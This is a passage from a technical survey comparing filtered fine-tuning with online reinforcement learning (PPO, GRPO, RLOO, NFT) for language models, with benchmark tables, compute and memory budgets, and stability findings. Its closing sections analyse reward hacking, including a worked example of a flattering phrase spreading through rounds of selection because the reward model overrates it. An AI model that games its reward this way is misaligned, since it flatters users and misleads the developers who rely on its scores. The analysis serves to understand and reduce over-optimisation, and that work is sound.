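and fits it to the wrong outputs by maximum likelihood. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which does not affect the gradient, gives the loss

$$L_{\text{NFT}} = \begin{cases} -\log \rho & \text{for a correct output,} \\[4pt] -\log \dfrac{1-p\rho}{1-p} & \text{for a wrong output,} \end{cases}$$

with $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ as before. With $p = 0.4$, the loss on a wrong output is 0 at the start of training, 0.41 if its probability has risen by half, and −0.51 if the policy no longer produces it. It can't fall below −0.51, so there is no endless push.

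The loss becomes infinite when a wrong output's probability has grown by a factor of $1/p$, so the practical version sets a minimum value, or floor, for the fraction $(1-p\rho)/(1-p)$. Chen and colleagues found that a floor near zero, which penalises wrong outputs very heavily when their probability rises, lowered performance. Their default floor of 1 keeps the penalty from exceeding its initial strength. The practical version also works token by token, gives hard prompts more weight and drops prompts whose outputs are all correct or all wrong. With a suitable prompt weight, its gradient equals GRPO's on fresh samples.

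Chen and colleagues compared the methods on six mathematics benchmarks, using a verifier and resampling throughout training. RFT here is filtered fine-tuning on the correct outputs. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

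RFT achieved 83% of NFT's improvement on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. Learning from failures therefore accounted for about a fifth of NFT's gain, and it required only one model in memory and a supervised loss. This suggests that the benefit of online RL in this experiment came mostly from using failures. Entropy fell under RFT and rose under NFT and DAPO, which agrees with the results for RAFT++.

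### Wrong answers with correct steps

A verifier that checks the final answer gives the whole output one label, though a wrong solution may go wrong only in its last line. Penalising the whole output therefore also penalises good steps that correct solutions share. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO raised the likelihood of correct outputs least on questions where the wrong outputs were partly correct. The penalty did not always explain the small increase, since on some of the questions training on correct outputs alone raised the likelihood even less.

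*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) found that training on a model's own correct solutions can amplify spurious correlations, because a solution may reach the right answer despite an irrelevant or faulty step. Labelling individual steps and penalising the bad ones helped the model unlearn these correlations.

Some wrong solutions contain enough sound reasoning that a model can learn by imitating them. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with the SFT loss, one on 19,000 long solutions with correct final answers and the other on 19,000 long solutions to the same prompts with wrong final answers. The copy trained on wrong answers scored 5 to 10% below the other, but far above the standard instruction-tuned model of that size. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that SFT on wrong solutions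 raised entropy and pass@k on tasks unlike the training data. Discarding every failed output can therefore discard useful demonstrations, particularly when the solutions are long and try several approaches.

How useful a low-scoring output is for training also depends on how it fails. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

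### Where ignoring failures costs more

The gap was much larger in a study of models that judge code. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to reason about two to five programs and name the only one that passes all its tests. The verifier gave a reward of 1 for the correct choice. RAFT and GRPO both sampled from the current policy and made the same number of updates, but RAFT trained only on the correct choices.

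GRPO chose correctly about 12.6 percentage points more often than RAFT at every model size. The smallest RAFT model scored 32.3%, hardly better than the 32.1% expected from guessing. At the larger sizes, RAFT's training reward levelled off or fell while GRPO's kept rising. Giving the RAFT models eight attempts each and combining their answers did not make up the difference. When the wrong programs were nearly correct, however, the gap almost disappeared at 14 billion parameters, with 65.2% for RAFT and 66.8% for GRPO.

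Guessing may explain part of this. A random choice is right about a third of the time, so many of the outputs that RAFT keeps contain reasoning that did not lead to the answer. GRPO penalises such reasoning in the two-thirds of cases where it fails, which offsets the correct guesses within each batch. Correct guesses are rarer in mathematics with open numerical answers. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their main comparison also used plain RAFT, without the ratio and clip, though they saw the same instability in other variants.

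Other comparisons fall between these extremes or near the upper one. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports that GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) on a counting task. The evidence on model size is mixed. The gap between RFT and NFT grew from 3.4 points at 7 billion parameters to 6.4 at 32 billion, but only the smaller model had specialised training in mathematics. In *Aletheia*, the gap in picking the best program was constant across model sizes, while the gap in ranking all the programs grew with size.

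The results support the claim that training on failures preserves variety and corrects for lucky successes, and that a training loop without failures needs another way to do both. They do not support the claim that negative examples are essential for improvement, since filtered fine-tuning achieved most of the gains in mathematics without them.

### When a reward model gives the score

All the comparisons above in which the reward is known used a verifier. A failed check usually means the answer is wrong, but a low reward-model score may only mean the other outputs scored higher. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to verifiers for this reason.

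Suppose a reward model scores four good replies 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5. Their average is 2.2, and GRPO gives them advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, which makes the first two less probable. A verifier would have passed all four, and GRPO would then have made no update. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns slight differences, which may be errors of the reward model, into full-sized updates. If four bad replies score −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.3, GRPO makes the last one more probable because its advantage is positive. *CoRPO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO with graded rewards, especially early in training, when most outputs are poor.

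Graded scores also remove the protection that GRPO gets from skipping prompts whose outputs all score the same. The scores for a prompt are almost never equal, so almost every prompt contributes an update, even when all its outputs are bad. Reinforce-Rej would have nothing to filter unless the developer chose a threshold for failure, and such thresholds are hard to compare across prompts.

A mistaken penalty can do as much damage as a mistaken reward. In the example with four outputs, penalising the correct output A lowers the success rate from 0.40 to 0.24, because most of the lost probability goes to C. Rewarding the wrong output C lowers it to 0.26. Filtered fine-tuning risks only mistaken rewards, but it selects the highest-scoring outputs, where overrated ones are most common.

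Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that over-optimisation often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. Their method estimates how easily each sign could change. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the output. An output's advantage, taken here as its score minus the group average, is then $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The smallest change in $w$ that brings the advantage to zero has length

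$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance set from the values of $\Delta_j$ in the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an output with $\Delta_j = 0.5$ keeps 80% of its weight and one with $\Delta_j = 0.125$ keeps 20%. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, with a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality, the method had the highest win rate in most settings. Ono and colleagues apply the correction to both positive and negative advantages, so the result doesn't show whether negative advantages are less reliable.

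Even verifiers vary in how reliable their rejections are. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains only on rejected outputs, for tasks where a rejection is reliable but a pass is not. On both models tested, the method had the best average pass@16 of the RL methods compared. It came second once, on the benchmark where the verifier missed the most wrong answers, leaving few failures to train on.

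Low scores from a reward model carry some information. In the RRHF experiments, most of the gain disappeared without the ranking loss, and in the summarisation tests with stale data, online DPO did better than SFT on the better of two outputs. Both methods compare outputs for the same prompt rather than treating a low score as a failure. The gap between two scores indicates how far to trust the comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would nearly always agree with the ranking when the gap is 3, but only slightly more than half the time when it is 0.1. A developer who wants to use low-scoring outputs as negative examples can therefore penalise only those that score far below the best for the same prompt, and leave the middle of the range out of training.

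## Sample efficiency, compute cost and stability compared

Experiments that compare filtered fine-tuning with online RL usually give both methods the same amount of one resource and let the others vary, so a method can look efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. The term "sample-efficient" may refer to prompts, generated outputs or updates.

### Six budgets

A training run uses prompts, rollouts, training tokens, optimiser steps, memory and time. Training tokens are the tokens used to compute the loss, counted each time they are used. An optimiser step is one update of the parameters.

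In October 2026, Lakshya Chaudhry compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO in *Is it RL or Data?*. In two of the comparisons, both methods had the same 100 prompts, the same verifier and 19,200 rollouts per run. The other budgets differed widely:

| | Filtered, easy prompts | GRPO, easy prompts | Filtered, mixed prompts | GRPO, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts generated | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
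| Rollouts in the loss | 13,834 | 19,200 | 7,961 | 19,200 |
| Training tokens (millions) | 47.2 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 23.0 |
| Optimiser steps | 6,920 | 300 | 1,992 | 300 |
| GPU-hours, three seeds | 21.3 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Extra GPU-hours for tuning | 30.1 | none | 22.1 | none |

On the easy prompts, filtered fine-tuning used nearly four times as many training tokens as GRPO, because more outputs passed the verifier than on the mixed prompts and the best setting in the tuning runs trained on them for eight epochs instead of four. On the mixed prompts, GRPO used more tokens and almost four times as many GPU-hours as filtered fine-tuning. The GPU-hour ratio overstates filtered fine-tuning's advantage, because GRPO's hours include generating the rollouts, while the filtered runs shared one set of rollouts and the table omits the compute used to generate it.

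GRPO also learned from fewer rollouts than its loss included. On the mixed prompts, the share of groups that produced no update because all eight outputs got the same reward rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25.

Methods that use the same number of rollouts can also differ in computation. Generating or scoring a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter of the model that processes it, and training on a token takes about 6. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, generating and scoring take 20 billion operations per token. GRPO trains on every output, which adds 42 billion. Best-of-32 selection trains on only one output in 32. Two passes over that output add 84 billion operations per token, or about 2.6 billion when averaged over all generated tokens. By this count, a rollout takes about 2.7 times as much computation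 in GRPO. The difference in time is smaller because generation, which produces one token at a time, uses the hardware less efficiently than training.

### Memory

PPO trains the policy and the value model, and also needs the frozen reward and reference models. A model in training takes up far more memory than a frozen one. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes for the weight, a more precise copy of it, its gradient and two running averages. A frozen parameter needs 2 bytes. If the reward model has 3 billion parameters and the others have 7 billion each, the requirements before counting intermediate results are:

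| Procedure | Models in memory | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model, reference model, reward model | 112 + 112 + 14 + 6 = 244 |
| GRPO with a reward model and a KL term | policy, reference model, reward model | 112 + 14 + 6 = 132 |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL term | policy | 112 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, while training | policy | 112 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, while generating | policy | 14 |
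| Filtered fine-tuning, while scoring | reward model | 6 |

The value model accounts for almost half of PPO's total memory use. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also attributes REINFORCE's lower memory use to its lack of a value model. Chaudhry's GRPO runs used a verifier and no KL term, so only the policy had to be held in memory, plus a second copy of its weights if separate software generated the text. Filtered fine-tuning therefore has a large memory advantage over PPO but little or none over this form of GRPO.

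An online RL system could also load its models one at a time, but it would have to swap them for every batch. RAFT swaps them once per round, and its runs lasted 10 to 18 rounds.

Memory limited how Dong and colleagues could compare RAFT with PPO. Full fine-tuning with PPO ran out of memory on eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, so they used LoRA for PPO and full fine-tuning for RAFT. They also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which agreed with human choices on 81.7% of validation pairs, compared with 75.8% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model didn't fit in memory alongside PPO's other models, so both methods used the smaller one. RAFT could have used the larger one because it scores outputs in a separate stage.

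### RAFT and PPO in 2023

RAFT and PPO started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and optimised the same learned reward model. Dong and colleagues tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates for PPO. Lower perplexity is better here because it means the model assigns higher probability to the replies that people preferred. The RAFT runs in the table sampled at temperature 1.0.

| Run | KL coefficient | Test reward | Perplexity |
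|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 0 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

In the paper's main comparison, RAFT with K = 32 achieved higher reward and lower perplexity than PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1. With K = 8, RAFT's reward was about the same as that of the higher-reward PPO run. RAFT's advantage was clearer in perplexity, which rose by 0.14 with K = 8 and by 0.69 in that PPO run. This perplexity advantage appeared only at rewards above about 1.85. RAFT's first rounds change the model considerably, and Dong and colleagues note that PPO may do better when a developer wants only a slight change.

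The fastest PPO setting took about 8.7 hours, compared with 5 to 7 for RAFT, but it used a KL coefficient of 0.01, unlike either PPO run in the table. LoRA reduces the compute needed for each update, which should have shortened PPO's training time but may also have limited the reward it could reach.

These results do not show that RAFT needs fewer samples than PPO. RAFT generated between 655,000 and 786,000 outputs before converging when it sampled 32 per prompt (K = 32), and between 246,000 and 295,000 when it sampled 8 (K = 8). PPO sampled one output per prompt, in batches of 2,048.

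Seven people compared replies to 100 test prompts without knowing which model wrote each reply. They preferred RAFT with K = 32 to PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. Against PPO with a coefficient of 0.05, RAFT won by 44 to 32, with 24 ties, a margin that could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4 as the judge, RAFT won at least twice as often as PPO in both comparisons. RAFT's replies averaged 156 tokens, compared with 128 for PPO with a coefficient of 0.1, and this difference in length may have influenced the judges.

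Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to benefit further from software that speeds up text generation, but doubted that PPO could use it. That difference has not lasted, since Chaudhry's GRPO runs generated every batch with vLLM, a fast inference engine.

### One filtered round against PPO

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared PPO with a single round of filtered fine-tuning, which they call expert iteration. Both started from a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions. The reward model learned from 10,000 comparisons made by either people or language models imitating human annotators. The table gives the share of 805 test instructions on which judges preferred each model's answer to the one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.7 points.

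| Training | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Expert iteration, one round | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-n for each answer, no training | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

With simulated feedback, PPO gained about twice as much as expert iteration. With human feedback, PPO gained 10.8 points, while expert iteration gained 1.4, which is within the uncertainty. Expert iteration also did worse than best-of-n, whose selected outputs it was trained to imitate.

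PPO also needed fewer rollouts. Expert iteration worked best with 16 outputs for each of 20,000 instructions, or 320,000 rollouts. PPO drew 512 rollouts per step and reached its best performance after 40 to 80 steps, or 20,480 to 40,960 rollouts. On eight A100 GPUs, expert iteration took about 4 hours for sampling and less than one for fine-tuning, while PPO reached its peak in under 2 hours.

These figures cover only the time to PPO's peak. Full runs lasted 390 steps, and a developer has to evaluate checkpoints to find the peak. PPO also samples every 512 rollouts from an updated policy, while the filtered loop never updates the policy it samples from, so the comparison provides little evidence about filtered fine-tuning over several rounds. Length may explain part of the difference in win rates. With human feedback, answers averaged 278 characters before this training, 458 after expert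 iteration and 683 after 40 steps of PPO, and the human annotators preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time.

### Filtered fine-tuning and RLOO at equal rollouts

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, made a closer comparison, in which both methods sampled K outputs per prompt from the policy during training and used the same learned reward model. Their online RL method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses the average reward of the other outputs as the baseline:

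$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

RLOO weights each output by the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of outputs sampled per prompt. GRPO instead divides that difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With K = 2 and rewards of 2.0 and 1.9, RLOO gives the outputs weights of +0.1 and −0.1. With rewards of 2.0 and −1.0, the weights are +3 and −3. In both cases, RAFT trains on the better output with weight 1 and ignores the other.

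The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and the HH-RLHF dialogues. GPT-4 compared each model's output with a reference text for the same prompt. Win rates, in per cent, were:

| Training | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
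| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat RAFT in every comparison at the same K. Its win rate, averaged over the three columns, was 5.2 points higher with K = 2 and 2.4 points higher with K = 4. RLOO with two outputs per prompt also matched or beat RAFT with four on test reward, so it needed about half as many rollouts. In the same comparison, its win rate was higher in two columns and about a point lower in the third. These runs used much smaller K than Dong and colleagues did, and the gap narrowed as K grew, so the results do not show how RLOO would compare with best-of-32 selection.

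Ahmadian and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before ranking the outputs. With larger penalty coefficients, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and moved further from the starting model. In RAFT the penalty affects only which output is selected, whereas in RLOO it also changes the size of the update.

**Noise in the reward.** They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to the scores. At the two higher levels, the reward fell much more under RAFT than under RLOO. A simple calculation suggests why. If the true scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, selecting the highest noisy score keeps 71% of the noise-free gain in true score when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 32% when it is 3 and 20% when it is 5. In RLOO, noise that averages zero makes individual updates vary more but doesn't change the expected update.

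Dong and colleagues found the opposite when they compared RAFT with PPO. Reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 slowed PPO's convergence and lowered its true reward, while RAFT with K = 32 stayed stable. This noise was mild compared with the levels that hurt RAFT in the later study, and PPO also has a value model that must learn from the noisy rewards. Ranking outputs therefore protects RAFT against shifts in reward scale and mild noise, but not against a reward model that often ranks outputs wrongly.

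Ahmadian and colleagues removed PPO's clip and then its probability ratio, and performance did not fall. The clip had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, because the policy changed slowly between batches. They argue that a pre-trained and fine-tuned model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so policy gradients are less erratic than in robotics or games. Their result applies to training that stays close to on-policy. The ratio and clip matter more when a loop makes several updates on old samples, as the RAFT++ results showed.

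PPO's results vary so much between these studies that implementation differences must account for part of the variation. PPO was well ahead of a single filtered round in *AlpacaFarm*, about level with RAFT at K = 8 in the 2023 comparison, and far behind RAFT in *Back to Basics*. In *Back to Basics*, the Llama model's dialogue replies averaged 16.5 tokens when trained with PPO, compared with about 60 with RLOO. Such short replies suggest that the PPO training run went wrong, so its 32.0% win rate is weak evidence about what PPO can achieve.

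### A controlled comparison with a verifier

The studies above used learned reward models, whereas Chaudhry used a verifier on a synthetic counting task in which each problem has one correct integer answer. In one problem, the model must find the integers from 3 to 51 that are even and divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and give the median, which is 652. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained it with LoRA.

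The experiment worked as follows:

1. Sample eight solutions to each problem from the starting model. Label a problem easy if at least six are correct, medium if two to five are, and hard otherwise.
2. Build a set of 100 easy prompts and a mixed set of 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard ones. A third, curated set keeps the 73 mixed prompts with at least one correct and one wrong solution among the eight.
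3. For filtered fine-tuning, sample 192 solutions per prompt from the starting model once, keep every distinct correct one, and train with the SFT loss.
4. For GRPO, make 300 updates, each on eight new solutions to each of eight prompts from the current policy.
5. Train three seeds per method and prompt set, and test each model on 300 new problems, one answer per problem.

Chaudhry tuned filtered fine-tuning over 27 runs, covering three learning rates and three numbers of passes for each prompt set. GRPO used a single recipe taken almost unchanged from earlier work on the same task. The starting model scored 67.3%. Average accuracy after training, in per cent, was:

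| Prompt set | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

Filtered fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, so GRPO's lead over it is about as large as GRPO's improvement over the starting model. Filtered fine-tuning did help when the model sampled answers at temperature 1.0, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. Better formatting could explain this gain, because a GRPO run that rewarded only proper formatting, whether or not the answer was correct, reached 60.3% on the same measure. GRPO with the correctness reward reached 70% to 77%.

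Most of the difference came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of them, the models trained on filtered solutions solved 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models solved 41% to 58%. Hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 7% of the filtered training examples (595 of 7,961). Chaudhry set no limit on the number of correct solutions per prompt, and a cap might have narrowed the gap.

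Filtered fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower when trained only on the curated prompts than when trained on the full mixed set. GRPO already ignores prompts whose outputs all get the same reward. Chaudhry had predicted that giving filtered fine-tuning the same selection would recover most of GRPO's lead, but it recovered none of it.

**Refreshing the data.** Another version of filtered fine-tuning trained on the curated prompts in three rounds, with 64 solutions per prompt in each round. The starting model generated the solutions for the first round, and the latest policy generated them for the next two. This took 14,016 rollouts in total, the same as the single-round version on those prompts. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which reduced GRPO's lead from 10.9 points to 7.7 (interval 3.7 to 11.7).

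The 3.2-point gain reflects more than fresher data, because the three rounds also kept more correct solutions (7,828 instead of 6,653) and made about 300 more updates. The gain is also close to the measurement error, since evaluating the same model on another machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of learning from failures, refreshing the data 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate and more rollouts.

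Chaudhry registered the comparison on curated prompts before training, but GRPO used 19,200 rollouts in that comparison and filtered fine-tuning used 14,016. The comparisons on easy and mixed prompts used equal rollouts, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. Chaudhry also added the three-round version later. GRPO's lead was similar with and without equal rollouts, so the extra rollouts probably do not explain it.

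GRPO's models wrote longer solutions, and the evaluation counted any solution that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong. The average share of test answers that reached this limit was as high as 8.7% for a GRPO prompt set, compared with at most 3.1% for single-round filtered fine-tuning. Even if every unfinished answer from the filtered models counted as correct and every one from GRPO as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, 26% to 48% of GRPO's answers reached the limit, which is too many for a firm conclusion.

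### Why other studies found a smaller gap

Xiong and colleagues found a difference of only a few tenths of a point between RAFT++ and GRPO on one mathematics model. RAFT++, the filtered method, sampled from the current policy at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry's main version sampled once and trained for several passes on the results from at most 100 prompts, whereas GRPO returned to each mixed prompt about 24 times and got new solutions each time. With so few prompts, new training data comes mainly from new solutions, so sampling only once is a particular disadvantage.

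Results with a learned reward model fit this explanation. In *Back to Basics*, RAFT used four samples per prompt from the policy in training and trailed RLOO by only 2.4 points. However, its single-round counterpart in *AlpacaFarm* was well behind PPO. Lanchantin and colleagues also found, using the DPO loss, that periodic refreshing did much better than no refreshing. These studies differ in model, task and baseline, so the pattern is only suggestive.

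Drawing fresh samples during training does not always make filtered fine-tuning perform as well as online reinforcement learning. Venkatkrishna and colleagues resampled throughout training and still found GRPO about 12.6 points ahead at judging code. Chaudhry's experiment covered one synthetic task and one small model, trained only with LoRA. It did not test filtered fine-tuning with new samples at every step, and Chaudhry presents the result as evidence that sampling only once from the starting model was insufficient on this task.

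### Settings that affect stability

RAFT adds the number of prompts per round, the temperature, K and an optional KL coefficient to the usual settings of supervised training. Chaudhry's tuning runs suggest that a wide range of settings works. With the mixed prompts, validation accuracy ranged from 57% to 67% over nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes. A score on 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 points, so much of that range may be noise. The highest learning rate with the most passes gave the lowest score with both the mixed and the curated prompts.

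PPO has more settings that can cause a run to fail, including some that descriptions of the algorithm may omit. Dubois and colleagues found that standard code normalised the advantages within each small batch, which made training unstable, so they normalised over all the rollouts in a step. Starting the value model from the reward model worked much better than starting it from the fine-tuned policy. They also had to change the KL coefficient with the source of the preferences, settling on 0.02 for human feedback and 0.002 for simulated feedback. Dong and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward so that it would start near zero for PPO. This cannot affect RAFT, because the ranking stays the same.

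GRPO and RLOO have no value model, so they avoid the choices that come with one. Chaudhry's GRPO runs beat the tuned filtered runs without a hyperparameter search of their own, which suggests that online RL does not always need extensive tuning. However, the recipe came from earlier experiments on the same kind of problem, and a developer with a new task or a learned reward model would not have that starting point. The limits on learning rate and refresh interval discussed earlier still apply.

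### Variation between runs

On Chaudhry's test problems, the standard deviation across three seeds was 1.0 to 1.1 points for single-round filtered fine-tuning. For GRPO it was 0.5 with the mixed prompts, 1.7 with the curated ones and 3.9 with the easy ones, where the three runs scored 70.0%, 75.3% and 77.7%. Three seeds give only a rough estimate. The filtered runs also shared one set of sampled solutions, so their spread excludes the variation from sampling new solutions.

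GRPO's variation with the easy prompts may come from having few informative groups. When the model already solves most prompts, few groups contain both correct and wrong solutions, so which prompts happen to produce a failure can influence the run. Chaudhry did not test this explanation, but the lower spread on mixed prompts is consistent with it.

This variation matters to a developer who has enough compute for only one run, because an expected lead of 8 points is less useful if that run may score 4 points below average. A second run doubles the compute.

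### How a failing run looks

PPO's text often deteriorates while its reward is still rising. Dong and colleagues found that perplexity worsened quickly as PPO's reward increased but stayed fairly stable with RAFT. Very short replies are another sign of deterioration. The Llama run described above produced them, and its perplexity was 40.4, compared with 27.6 for RLOO with K = 4. These changes aren't visible from reward alone, so a developer should also track length, perplexity and the KL divergence from the starting model.

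GRPO's solutions may instead grow until they hit the length limit. The reward then falls because more outputs are unfinished, even if the reasoning has not become worse. To distinguish truncation from worse reasoning, Chaudhry generated new answers with twice the limit, and GRPO's lead on the curated prompts grew from 10.9 to 15.0 points. Online updates can also damage a model when the reward is uninformative from the start. In one GRPO run with random rewards, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%.

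Filtered fine-tuning fails less visibly than online reinforcement learning, because the SFT loss can keep falling after accuracy on new problems has stopped improving, as happened with Chaudhry's single-round models. Faults in the training data can also harm it quickly. Chaudhry's first filtered runs did not train the token that marks the end of an output, and the share of unfinished validation answers rose to 36%. Training that token fixed the problem, but Chaudhry had to restart all the tuning runs.

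### Stopping and inspecting a run

Each round of filtering produces a dataset that the developer can inspect and clean before training on it. If the resulting model is worse, the developer can return to the previous model, filter the same outputs differently, and train again.

Online RL leaves developers less time to inspect outputs before the policy learns from them. Chaudhry's GRPO runs generated 300 batches of 64 outputs and updated the policy on each batch as soon as the verifier had scored it. Developers can save the outputs, but can only read them after the policy has been updated. During the run, they have to rely mostly on automatic checks, such as pausing training when the average length or the KL divergence leaves a chosen range.

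Both methods require saving copies of the model at regular intervals, because the final copy may not be the best. PPO in *AlpacaFarm* usually peaked within the first fifth of its 390 steps, so a developer who kept only the last model would have lost part of the improvement. Dong and colleagues ended a run once the reward had stayed near the same level for three rounds in a row. Such a rule saves compute, but detecting a drop in true quality requires a separate evaluation of the saved copies.

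To resume an interrupted filtered fine-tuning run between rounds, a developer needs the policy's weights and the list of remaining prompts. For PPO, the developer also needs the value model, the state of both optimisers and, if the KL coefficient adapts during training, as it did in Dong and colleagues' runs, its current value.

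## Effects on alignment quality

The reward score can rise during training because the model's outputs have improved or because the model has learned to write what the reward model overrates. Most runs involve some of both. Training can also damage skills and habits that the reward does not measure, and the score does not reflect this damage.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a reward model's score for an output is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of eight scores averages 1.42 × √2 = 2.01 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to this gain because they have the same variance. On average, the selected output is about 1.0 better than the mean, and its score overstates its quality by about 1.0. Selecting with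 a perfect score would have improved quality by 1.42.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normal with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}\, s.$$

With equal variances, each extra point of score raises expected quality by half a point. Stricter selection therefore never lowers expected quality under this rule, so errors of this kind cannot explain a run in which quality falls while the score rises.

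The effect of the reward model's errors depends on whether the trained model can learn them. If the errors follow no pattern across prompts, the model cannot reproduce them on new prompts. The errors on its new outputs average zero again, so quality and score both rise by about 1.0. The errors make selection less effective, but they don't build up.

If the reward model's errors follow a pattern, such as higher scores for a confident tone, the policy learns that pattern along with the real improvements. Three rounds of best-of-8, each learned perfectly, are equivalent to one round of best-of-512. They would raise the score by about 4.3, and half of that increase would be error.

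### How an exploitable flaw spreads

Some flaws are rare in the starting model's outputs but strongly affect the score. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a flattering phrase that adds three standard deviations to the score and nothing to quality. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected outputs perfectly, the share containing the phrase grows as follows:

| Rounds of best-of-8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
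| Outputs with the phrase | 1% | 7% | 37% | 89% |

By the third round, selection mostly favours answers that contain the phrase, and only slightly favours better ones. If the phrase also makes answers worse, quality can fall while the score rises.

Online RL compounds the flaw through many small updates. In the one-parameter policy used earlier, if a share $p$ of outputs contains the phrase and the phrase adds $c$ to the reward, the expected update is proportional to $c\,p(1-p)$. The update is about 25 times as large when half the outputs contain the phrase as when 1% do. A flaw's effect can therefore be hard to notice for many updates and then grow quickly.

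A KL penalty limits this spread but does not stop it. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $c = 3$ and reward measured in standard deviations, the phrase would appear in 17% of outputs at $\beta = 1$ and 80% at $\beta = 0.5$.

### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure true quality on a large scale, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

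1. Take a GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, as the starting policy. Most runs used one with 1.2 billion parameters.
2. Generate pairs of outputs and let the gold model label the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.
4. Optimise against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and score the results with the gold model.

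Best-of-n sampling selected outputs without fine-tuning the model, so the experiment covers the selection step of filtered fine-tuning but not the learning that follows. PPO ran without a KL penalty except in one set of tests.

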